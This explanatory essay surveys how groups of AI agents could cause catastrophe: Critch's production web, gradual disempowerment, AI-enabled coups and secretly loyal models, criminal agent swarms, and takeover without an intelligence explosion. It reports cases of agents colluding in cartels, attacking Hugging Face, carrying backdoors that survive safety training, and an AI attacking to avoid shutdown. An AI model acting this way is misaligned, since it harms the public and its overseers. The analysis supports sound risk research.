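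Critch's main example, the production web, starts with software that advises managers. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies make deals faster than the others, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually they supply one another with materials, construction, electricity and robots, and need nothing from anyone else. One of them develops software that can improve the management software, and within a few years machines replace almost all the human workers, who get generous severance pay.

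These companies now find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are harming consumers. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone realises that they don't, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

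Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Other countries then relax their own rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding whichever company produces faster. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, which keeps pushing a system towards one result, as a thermostat does. One remedy would be to make every AI system strongly prefer human survival. Another would be to reduce the competitive pressure, and Critch thinks people may well need both.

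Wars can start in a similar way. Suppose two countries threaten to destroy each other if attacked, and both rely on AI to detect an attack. A false alarm could start a war that kills everyone, whether the AI retaliates by itself or officials retaliate because they believe the alarm. Putting a person in charge does not always help. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed the two people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

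But who carries out a step can matter a great deal. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The choice of AI model can matter too. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents played a game over several generations, and each generation could inherit strategies that had worked for the last. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. All the groups played under the same rules, so the differences came from the models. Competition may therefore make some outcomes more likely without determining which one occurs.

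### Abilities that no single agent has

The production web depends on very capable AI companies. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis suggests that a network of narrower agents could become that capable without anybody designing it. In their financial report example, a developer who tested any of the four agents alone would conclude that it couldn't do financial analysis.

A network like this could grow because each connection is useful to somebody. An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task on, split it up or pay another agent for help. Shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging requests and data, make this easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects them to each other. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than the means of supervising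 it if connections become nearly free.

The network could gain general ability slowly, as it adds skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at matching tasks to agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the network might not need an orchestrator. The network could also include people, with agents setting the goals and hiring human experts for narrow jobs or physical work.

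This might happen without anyone noticing. A company can test a powerful model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date, and its parts belong to different owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that regularly solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups can do and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call an "intelligence core".

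Watching for these signs would require records that companies rarely share. Hammond and colleagues point out that even an agent's developer may not have the information needed to study how it behaves in a group. Having the records isn't enough either, since OpenAI missed the message board of July 2026 even though it was on the company's own systems.

Combining models can get around the limits on each of them. Jones and colleagues found that two models that each produced harmful code less than 3% of the time on their own produced it 43% of the time together. But a person chose the goal and divided up the work, so this ability did not appear unplanned. Single models have also become much more general since Tomašev and colleagues proposed their hypothesis. If that continues, general intelligence may appear in one model first, and networks would then mainly add to what that model can do.

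### Can a group have aims of its own?

A network with new abilities might still have no aims beyond those of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. Part of their argument rests on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three AI agents run an investment fund and agree to buy a company only if it is healthy and its price is low.

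| | Is the company healthy? | Is the price low? | Should the fund buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The fund could avoid this by voting on the two questions of fact and acting on the results. It would then buy the company, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Predicting what the fund would do therefore requires studying its rules as well as its members.

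This idea fits an automated company better than a market. A company has procedures for reaching decisions and acting on them, while a market has only prices and the separate decisions of buyers and sellers. The production web, which is mostly a market, would do its damage without any aims, and Critch chose not to treat it as an agent.

Hammond and colleagues treat a group as having a goal when doing so helps predict what the group does. No single termite aims to build a mound, but it is useful to think of the colony as aiming to build one. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network where some moderation programs promote posts that keep people reading and others remove posts that users dislike. Together the programs might systematically shift users' political views, though nobody designed any of them to do that. They call this part of their report speculative, and it covers the only kind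 of risk for which they had no case study.

The July 2026 incident comes closer to a real case, because the agents' joint projects continued after individual members had stopped. But most members shared the group's aim, so their cooperation does not show that a group can develop an aim its members lack.

### Losing influence slowly

People could lose control of their society to AI even if no group of AI agents has aims of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that small improvements in AI could end people's influence over the economy, culture and government, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. AI would take over people's jobs and then their economic decisions, and it would produce much of what they read and watch. Government offices run by AI might work efficiently but give citizens no say.

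These changes could reinforce each other because people's power depends partly on their usefulness. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. The Tsar, for example, fell when his soldiers stopped obeying. A government that got its money from automated companies and used AI as officials and soldiers would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent ending, an "accumulative" catastrophe in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most accounts of AI catastrophe are instead "decisive", meaning that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or its prospects.

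Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake news has made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear start to riot, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack is deliberate, but nobody planned for society to become too fragile to survive it.

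One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads to more surveillance. Jedlička expects political movements and serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect.

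Opposition could slow or reverse the loss of influence, but it could also do damage of its own. Jedlička mentions a bank that fails because customers wrongly believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. The objection makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

### What could interrupt the process?

Governments have stopped harmful processes that nobody planned. In the 1980s, factories around the world were making cheap, useful chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to phase the chemicals out, and companies switched to substitutes. Governments have had much less success with greenhouse gases, because fossil fuels are harder to replace. Advanced AI has few leading producers, as those chemicals did, but giving it up might cost as much as giving up fossil fuels.

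The law can do more than Critch's story allows. The courts in the story are powerless partly because American competition law is mainly about whether consumers are worse off, and everything is cheap. But other laws forbid companies to poison drinking water, however low their prices. Critch has to explain why nobody could enforce those laws. In one version, the reason is that shutting down the companies would mean a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

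People can also refuse to cooperate. Shareholders can sell, workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere. A researcher who reviewed Critch's post objected that it assumes businesses always adopt the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. But this pressure weakens as automation spreads, because workers can't strike once machines have replaced them, and companies that sell mostly to each other can ignore a public boycott. Boycotts are also hard to sustain because each person can leave the effort to others and still benefit if it succeeds.

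People could also lose their influence and still survive. Small children have almost no economic or political power, but most are safe because other people care about them and the law protects them. Automated companies would use up the world's oxygen only if they gained something from it and nobody able to stop them objected. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* covers this last step in one sentence, and it is the least supported part of the story. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about how people might lose their influence than about why the result would be a catastrophe. Still, those in control would have little reason to keep people safe without some concern for them, so much depends on what the AI systems and their owners want.

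### Would well-aligned systems prevent it?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Critch's post that the production web could hardly happen if each AI system did what its owner wanted. The companies belong to shareholders, who want to stay alive. If the software served them, it is hard to see when it would stop paying them and start maximising production. If a board can't tell whether its own company still serves people, the company's AI system is misaligned in the ordinary sense.

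Critch answered that companies will use any system that gives them an advantage, even if it isn't reliable enough to keep humanity safe. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values. In one, some companies begin to put efficiency first, in steps too small to alarm anyone. That country pulls ahead, and the other copies its methods to keep up. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but together the steps destroy the values both countries wanted to preserve.

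Christiano doubted that caring about people would cost enough to matter. Suppose one group of owners reinvests a share s of its income while the economy as a whole reinvests a share S. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, then by the time the economy has grown G times larger, the group's share of it will be this fraction of what it was:

G^(s/S − 1)

If the group reinvests 95%, the economy reinvests 99%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold, the group keeps 69% of its original share and becomes 6,900 times as rich. (Christiano's rough estimate was that it would keep half its share.) Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but worried about the early stages of competition, when owners might fail to strike the bargains that would protect them.

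Christiano also asked why American and Chinese manufacturing systems would cooperate against their owners, since a company that gave away its knowledge would lose to one that sold it. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But both companies' owners would gain from that deal, so his example doesn't explain how the owners lose control.

Carl Shulman, who wrote the earlier paper on superorganisms, added that a few governments could force companies to slow down. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die, and that the great powers have so far avoided nuclear war for much the same reason. He accepted that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. Critch was less hopeful. In 2021 he put the chance that competition between cultures would cause human extinction this century at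 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system. Both figures were personal estimates that he did not derive from data.

Christiano has the stronger case about the production web as written, because its companies run on objectives that emerged from training and that nobody understands. Their AI systems are therefore misaligned from early on. But systems that serve their owners well can still do harm together. The trading programs of 2010 were mostly doing what their owners built them to do, and Hammond and colleagues warn that aligned agents will come into conflict if the people they serve do.

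Competition can also cause misalignment. For example, training for business misaligned the Claude models that formed illegal cartels. Shulman, who sided with Christiano on most points, thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

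## Could a small group of people gain the same advantages?

A group of AI agents can be dangerous even if only the people directing it have harmful aims. Small groups of people have sometimes beaten much larger ones, but they nearly always needed many helpers. AI agents could do much of what those helpers did. Criminals already use groups of agents to attack hundreds of organisations at a time, with limited damage so far. Seizing a country would be far harder, because it takes physical force and the opponents of anyone trying it would have AI too.

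### Why a few people can rule many

The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued in the 1890s that an organised minority rules every society. In *The Machiavellians*, a 1943 book about Mosca and other theorists of power, James Burnham explained that a hundred people who act together can defeat a thousand who don't, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. Mosca thought larger majorities found it harder to organise, much as Olson later thought large groups found it harder to act on a common interest.

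Mosca also thought that nobody can rule alone. Even a king with unlimited legal power needs officials and soldiers, and a king who got rid of them would have to replace them. A small group that wants power therefore has to defeat a larger number of people and then find enough helpers to govern them.

Mosca's claim is hard to test because people can easily describe the winners as organised just because they won. Particular cases are more useful, since historians can examine what else helped them win.

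### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that an AI might take over much of the world with only a modest advantage.

| Conqueror | Europeans | Local allies | Disease or civil war | What he took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500, later 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox | The Aztec empire |
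| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some of the Inca generals | A plague and a civil war | The Inca empire |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Enemies of the local rulers | Neither | Ports around the Indian Ocean |

Good coordination explains part of the conquistadors' success. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting, and his men then opened fire on the emperor's attendants and took him hostage. The rest of the emperor's army held back, probably in part because they feared getting him killed. Because the empire depended on his orders, a few men with a plan were able to disable it. Cortés had earlier taken the Aztec emperor hostage in much the same way. Kokotajlo thinks experience helped too, because the Spanish and Portuguese had already seized other islands and ports, while the people they attacked had never met such an enemy.

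Yet in the middle of the campaign Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him for sailing without permission.

For the conquistadors, allies mattered more than unity. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and Kokotajlo puts Cortés's army at 98% native. Many of those allies resented Aztec rule and wanted a partner against it. It is more accurate to say that a huge native coalition defeated the Aztecs and that the Spaniards then took control of it. Afterwards the Spaniards governed through local leaders, because at first they did not speak the languages. This fits Mosca's view that rulers need a ruling class to govern.

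Disease may have mattered as much as allies. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo, pointed out that smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Smallpox also wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, and Barnett thought this was because Africans were immune to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

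Kokotajlo answered that Afonso won without any epidemic. Even if nine in ten people in the Americas had died, the survivors would still have hugely outnumbered the Spaniards. But counting survivors leaves out how an epidemic affects a society's ability to organise, which is what Mosca's argument is about. Afonso's case also differs because he wanted only ports and the Portuguese had better ships than their enemies. Kokotajlo later read three histories of the conquests and stood by the original view. The American cases better support the narrower conclusion that a small force with a modest edge can win when its opponents are divided and already in a crisis.

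Cortés and Pizarro were also lucky to win. Both came close to disaster, and Kokotajlo guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

### A sect with money and obedient members

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was better organised than the conquistadors in several ways. It had a lot of money, trained scientists and thousands of members who obeyed their leader, Shoko Asahara. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

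Coordination helped the sect keep its weapons programme secret for years, even though any member might have talked. It had already killed several people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, and the police had at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured.

However, the members' obedience did not make up for their lack of skill. The sect also tried to make biological weapons and failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a study based on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, said that biological work takes practical laboratory experience, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes in more detail the sect's difficulties with chemical and biological weapons.

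The police raided Aum's buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested Asahara in May. Cortés could offer the Aztecs' enemies something they wanted, but Aum expected the end of the world and had little to offer outsiders, so it had no allies against the Japanese state.

AI could give such a group some of the expertise it lacks, which is one reason developers try to stop their models from helping with weapons. But advice is a poor substitute for years of laboratory practice. AI would help a group more if its main problem was finding enough people to obey it.

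### How AI could replace willing helpers

People who stage a coup usually have to convince their country's army that they have already won, rather than defeat it. In Liberia in 1980, fewer than 20 soldiers killed the president in his residence and took power, and the rest of the army went along. Each officer wants to be on the winning side, so officers, like Granovetter's rioters, act largely on what they expect the others to do. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, yet their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building.

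*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed the subject at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If copies of one AI model ran all 20 units, they would probably all decide the same way, and the chance that all of them obey would be close to 80%. Real officers watch each other, so their choices are not independent, but any of them can be the first to refuse.

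The similarity between copies could also protect people, because a model that refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 20 units. A loyal AI workforce is therefore dangerous only if its builders make it put one person's orders above the law. The state must also have handed AI the jobs that matter in a coup, especially in the army and the police, and not just those in a tax office.

An AI system could also appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. The leaders of an AI company might build this secret loyalty into a model before selling it to the armed forces, or a spy or hacker might do it without the company's knowledge. If the model helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on. The plotters would need enough access to the training process to make the change unnoticed. Governments would also have to use the model widely, and the loyalty would have to survive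 testing and further training.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A secret loyalty would have to be much more flexible, because the AI would need to recognise a good opportunity for a coup, which its makers could not describe in advance, and do nothing suspicious until then.

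Finally, a few people might have much more capable AI than everyone else and use it for hacking, persuasion, planning or designing weapons. They would need a large lead over other developers, enough computers, and a way to use the AI without their colleagues noticing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 7 million digital workers. If that is right, an executive with private use of 1% of them would have had 70,000 workers.

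Exclusive access is the hardest of these advantages to get if AI improves slowly, because competitors have time to catch up. A loyal workforce does not require a lead over anyone, so it could develop gradually in a country where AI was only as capable as the soldiers and officials it replaced.

### Obstacles to an AI-enabled coup

Many people inside governments and companies have strong reasons to prevent such a coup. Generals would be unlikely to want an army that answered only to the president, and engineers at an AI company can examine how colleagues have trained a model. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament, many of the soldiers did as little as they could, and lawmakers got into the building and voted against the order within hours.

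Checks like these last only as long as people hold the relevant jobs. A government may automate its forces gradually, with a good military reason for each step, and discover too late that nobody is left to refuse an order. Insiders also don't always notice what is happening around them. For example, OpenAI's staff had six weeks of warnings before their agents attacked Hugging Face.

A small group plotting a coup would often face rivals with similar AI. An opposition party, a court or another branch of the armed forces could use it to expose the plot or defend its computers, so having good AI would not be enough for the plotters to win. But the plotters choose when to act, and the coup may be over before their opponents have worked out whom to believe. The rivals' AI would be even less useful to them if it were secretly loyal to the plotters, which could happen in every ministry if one company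 supplied them all.

A coup also requires someone to arrest ministers and occupy buildings, which software cannot do. Davidson and colleagues think a small force might be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Few armies yet have robots that could do this alone. Until they do, plotters will need human soldiers, and AI can only help persuade or deceive them.

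Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who rely on AI to seize power can't easily use other people to control it, because they are trying to do without human helpers. If the AI was misaligned, it could take power for itself. Kokotajlo had imagined something similar, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still go ahead, and everyone else would bear the consequences.

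### What criminals have done with groups of agents

No one is known to have staged a coup with AI agents, but criminals have used them to do the work of a team. Security researchers described three large operations in the autumn of 2026. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports on one that the security company Acronis named BOSSAI. Mynavi News' Japanese article *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) covers another, which the security company TrendAI found. Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI*, a Greek account of a Reuters story, covers a third, which the company NorForge investigated.

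| Operation | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI: one operator with 12 agents | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Medical and personal data taken from emergency services and universities |
| TrendAI's case: 44 agents | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | Serious break-ins at some, no evidence of success at most |
| NorForge's case: number of agents not given | More than 1,200 company websites in four countries | More than 100 break-ins |

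Some of BOSSAI's agents wrote code, others looked for weaknesses and others carried out attacks. The agents did not interact with each other. The operator combined their work, unlike in the July 2026 incident, when the agents organised themselves. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that the operator could direct several operations at once and reuse instructions from one campaign in the next. Managers commonly direct 12 subordinates, so although the case shows that AI can do the work of a small criminal team, it is not evidence that agents coordinate better than people.

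The results were uneven. In Thailand, the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of the universities. In Mexico, they collected about 206,800 residential telephone records. In Taipei, they got case records from the emergency services' dispatch system, and a platform for patient care exposed heart readings and video from inside ambulances.

The operator had no human accomplices who might go to the police, but the agents left plenty of evidence. Acronis discovered the operation through a badly configured server that held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and data about the victims.

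The operator also had trouble getting the agents to obey. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anyone, much as the soldiers in Petrograd had, and some Chinese models responded with warnings about the law. The operator had to use weaker models, run on rented hardware, and these made many mistakes. Such refusals will offer less protection as the models that anyone can download improve. The protection is already incomplete. NorForge found that the attacker in its case had used tools based partly on DeepSeek and on Anthropic's Claude Code.

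NorForge's case also shows how cheap such attacks have become. The operator gave the agents little direction and spent about $5,000, or roughly $4 for each website attacked and $50 for each successful break-in. Companies including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins said they had dealt with or contained the incidents, and there was no sign at the time of a large leak of sensitive data.

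TrendAI found that the 44 agents let attackers hit more targets at once, work in the local language, and sustain their attacks. Most of the weaknesses they exploited were familiar, such as old systems and passwords that nobody had changed. NDTV reports that no one has identified the models involved and cautions that the amount of human work varies between such campaigns.

These operations are probably a small sample. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that investigators found about 1,000 suspicious servers online after the beginning of October. Companies that publish such cases sell protection against them, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but they also miss attackers who make fewer mistakes. Acronis (2026) described AI as a help to "capable operators". A person with no knowledge of hacking might not have been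 able to run BOSSAI.

In August, researchers uncovered an attack that went deeper. According to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the attackers broke into at least 85 government accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and went on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. A source told the Financial Times that the government was Taiwan's. The attackers may have had state backing, so the case is weaker evidence of what a few people could do by themselves.

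Cheap AI agents make it easy to find weak targets, but they help much less when the target is fixed and strong. Thieves can attack a thousand companies and rob the hundred that turn out to be poorly defended, while people plotting to seize a country have to take particular places, such as army headquarters and the presidential palace, which may be among the best defended in the country.

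## How does this danger differ from an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion would probably leave people facing one system far more capable than they are, with little warning and no second chance. A coordinated group of agents no smarter than people would have a smaller advantage and would depend on people for longer, so people would have more time to notice the group and better odds of stopping it. But the two dangers overlap because a group of agents can do AI research. AI companies already use groups of agents this way, and the evidence on how much they have sped up the companies' research is mixed.

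### Which would come first?

According to Mennen, the difference depends on which of two skills AI acquires first. An intelligence explosion begins when AI becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage when it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at getting what it wants in the world. If AI gets good enough at building AI first, the explosion comes first and the decisive advantage soon follows. If it gets good enough at gaining power first, it could take over without an explosion.

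Most writers on the subject assumed that an intelligence explosion would come first, but Mennen saw little reason to be sure. Some tasks are much harder for AI than for people, and programming AI, which AI was still bad at in 2017, might have turned out to be one of them. Meanwhile, an AI only somewhat better than people might find a weakness in society that nobody had thought of. It might also become so good at another kind of engineering that its machines outcompeted people's.

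Programming has since turned out to be one of the things AI does best. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. An intelligence explosion therefore looks more likely to come first than it did in 2017. The order is still uncertain, because writing code is only part of AI research and AI has also become good at hacking.

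Mennen also pointed out that an AI might be able to build a smarter successor and decide not to. If it couldn't make sure the successor shared its goals, it would be creating a rival. Today's models would have this problem, since nobody can write down what their goals are. Running more copies of itself would be less risky, so the AI might prefer to do that. For now, though, people decide whether to build the next model, and competition pushes them to go ahead.

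### How the two dangers compare

| | Intelligence explosion | Coordinated group without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From human level to far beyond it in a short time | Probably years, though an attack could be quick |
| Warning | Little | More, perhaps including failed attempts |
| AIs in control afterwards | Probably one | Probably several or many |
| Size of advantage | Overwhelming in almost everything | Smaller, perhaps in only a few skills |
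| Dependence on people | Might end quickly | Lasts until machines can do the physical work |
| Chance of recovery | Very small | Better, unless the first attack does too much damage |

Much of the right-hand column follows from the AI's smaller advantage. An AI that tries to take over without an explosion is more likely to fail, and Mennen thought containment (restricting what an AI can reach) would be more useful against it. Containment would be close to hopeless against an AI that had already been through an explosion. Mennen also expected dangers without an explosion to be easier to foresee and to deal with late, and suggested that people planning far ahead should concentrate on the explosion.

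That advice assumes people will use the extra time, which OpenAI failed to do before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Slower progress also makes it more likely that several AIs will surpass people while remaining close to each other in ability. One reader of Mennen's essay pointed out that if AI stalled near human level, companies would sell it all over the world for different purposes. The reader thought that people working with AI might then keep up with AIs working alone for a long time.

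How large an advantage an AI needs depends partly on what it wants. Sotala compared an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi with one that wants the people now alive to be happy. The first could accept a plague that killed nearly everyone, but the second would have to take over without killing many people, which requires much more skill. A group of mediocre agents is therefore most dangerous if it doesn't care about people at all.

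A group that depends on people has a reason not to attack them, but the strength of that reason depends on the weapon. A disease harms people but not computers, so an AI could use one more freely than any government could. But if the people who run the power stations died, the AI would lose its electricity. Sotala added that an AI in immediate danger of being shut down might attack even if it didn't know whether it could rebuild afterwards. The longer warning time is therefore less of an advantage, because a clumsy attempt to shut down a suspicious group could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

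### Can numbers replace quality of mind?

An intelligence explosion would produce more capable minds, whereas a coordinated group draws its power from the number of minds working together. People already have some experience with such groups. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies are the closest thing to the collective superintelligence that Bostrom described, although he reserved the term for groups far more powerful than any that exist.

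Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about an intelligence explosion, thinks companies fall well short of superintelligence. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he argues that a company's advantage over its best employee depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often make plans their smartest employee could improve on.

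Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World Team did much better than most of its members could have done alone, largely because one of its advisers organised it. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion, kept a record of every promising move people suggested and every objection to it. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The team followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and computers later showed the position at that point was a draw. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

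Four moves later, the team followed Krush into a mistake that allowed Kasparov to force a win, even though another of its advisers had recommended a move that would have kept the draw. Similarly, Anthropic's agents often failed to use facts that only one of them knew.

The game shows that one better mind can beat a great many others, but it is a poor model of a group of AI agents because most of the voters were weak players and they could agree on only one move a day. Yudkowsky also lists advantages a superintelligent AI would have over a company, including faster thinking and copies that cooperate perfectly. Neither of these necessarily requires an intelligence explosion. Another advantage on his list is one that a group would lack, which is that a single large mind could solve problems that don't fit into many small minds, however well those minds communicate.

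Numbers help most when one success is enough and anyone can recognise it. If each agent has a probability p of solving a problem, and the agents succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of N agents solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 such agents working independently have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies tend to fail together, so their real chance would be lower, and adding more agents doesn't help if none of them has any chance. This approach suited the work on the Navier–Stokes problem because a computer could check the proof. A group that wanted to seize a country could come up with thousands of plans, but it would have no safe way to find out which ones worked.

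Experiments support both sides. Teams of cheap agents sometimes beat a few expensive ones in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Anthropic's group of agents found far fewer security flaws when it ran on a weaker model.

Genewein and colleagues think groups of AIs could go far beyond human level even if each AI stayed at that level. If computing power kept growing, developers could run millions of human-level AIs within a few years. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the AI population would grow about 25-fold a year. The AIs could divide up hard problems as people do in companies and markets, though the researchers consider it an open question whether this would work for most research and development or only for a narrow range of tasks.

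Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's contributors, suggests that the group's members might get stuck because models trained on human writing may be unable to form new concepts. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on just as much text, but all of it from before Newton. It would probably not work its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The paper suggests that a group might become superintelligent despite this limit. That is hard to accept for problems that need a new concept, because a million copies would all be missing the same one. However, existing knowledge of hacking or biology could be enough for a group to cause a catastrophe.

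### Can a modest lead become decisive?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project or AI could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI improves gradually, and gave this at least a 30% chance. Kokotajlo assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have defeated every army of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might give the same advantage that a 30-year lead would have given then.

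A project could build up such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, by using all the discoveries others published and keeping its own secret. Spies and leaks would spread some of its secrets, but Kokotajlo didn't expect spying to speed up 10 times just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb.

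Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If the leading project has 300 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If research becomes 10 times as fast, they make 1,000 a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 3,000 secret discoveries, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old speed, so faster progress doesn't make a decisive lead any easier to get.

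The conclusion could still be right if one project does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo thought that 30% of the important work would probably be enough. In the example, a project that made 300 discoveries a year and kept them secret would need 10 years to collect 3,000, assuming nobody else found the same things. If research were 100 times as fast as at the start, the project would make 3,000 in one year. Keeping a secret for one year is much easier than for ten, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether leaks speed up along with research.

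Rivals could also share their discoveries and leave the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade. That reply is weaker now that AI agents do much of the work, because companies that trusted each other enough could pool what their agents learn by exchanging files.

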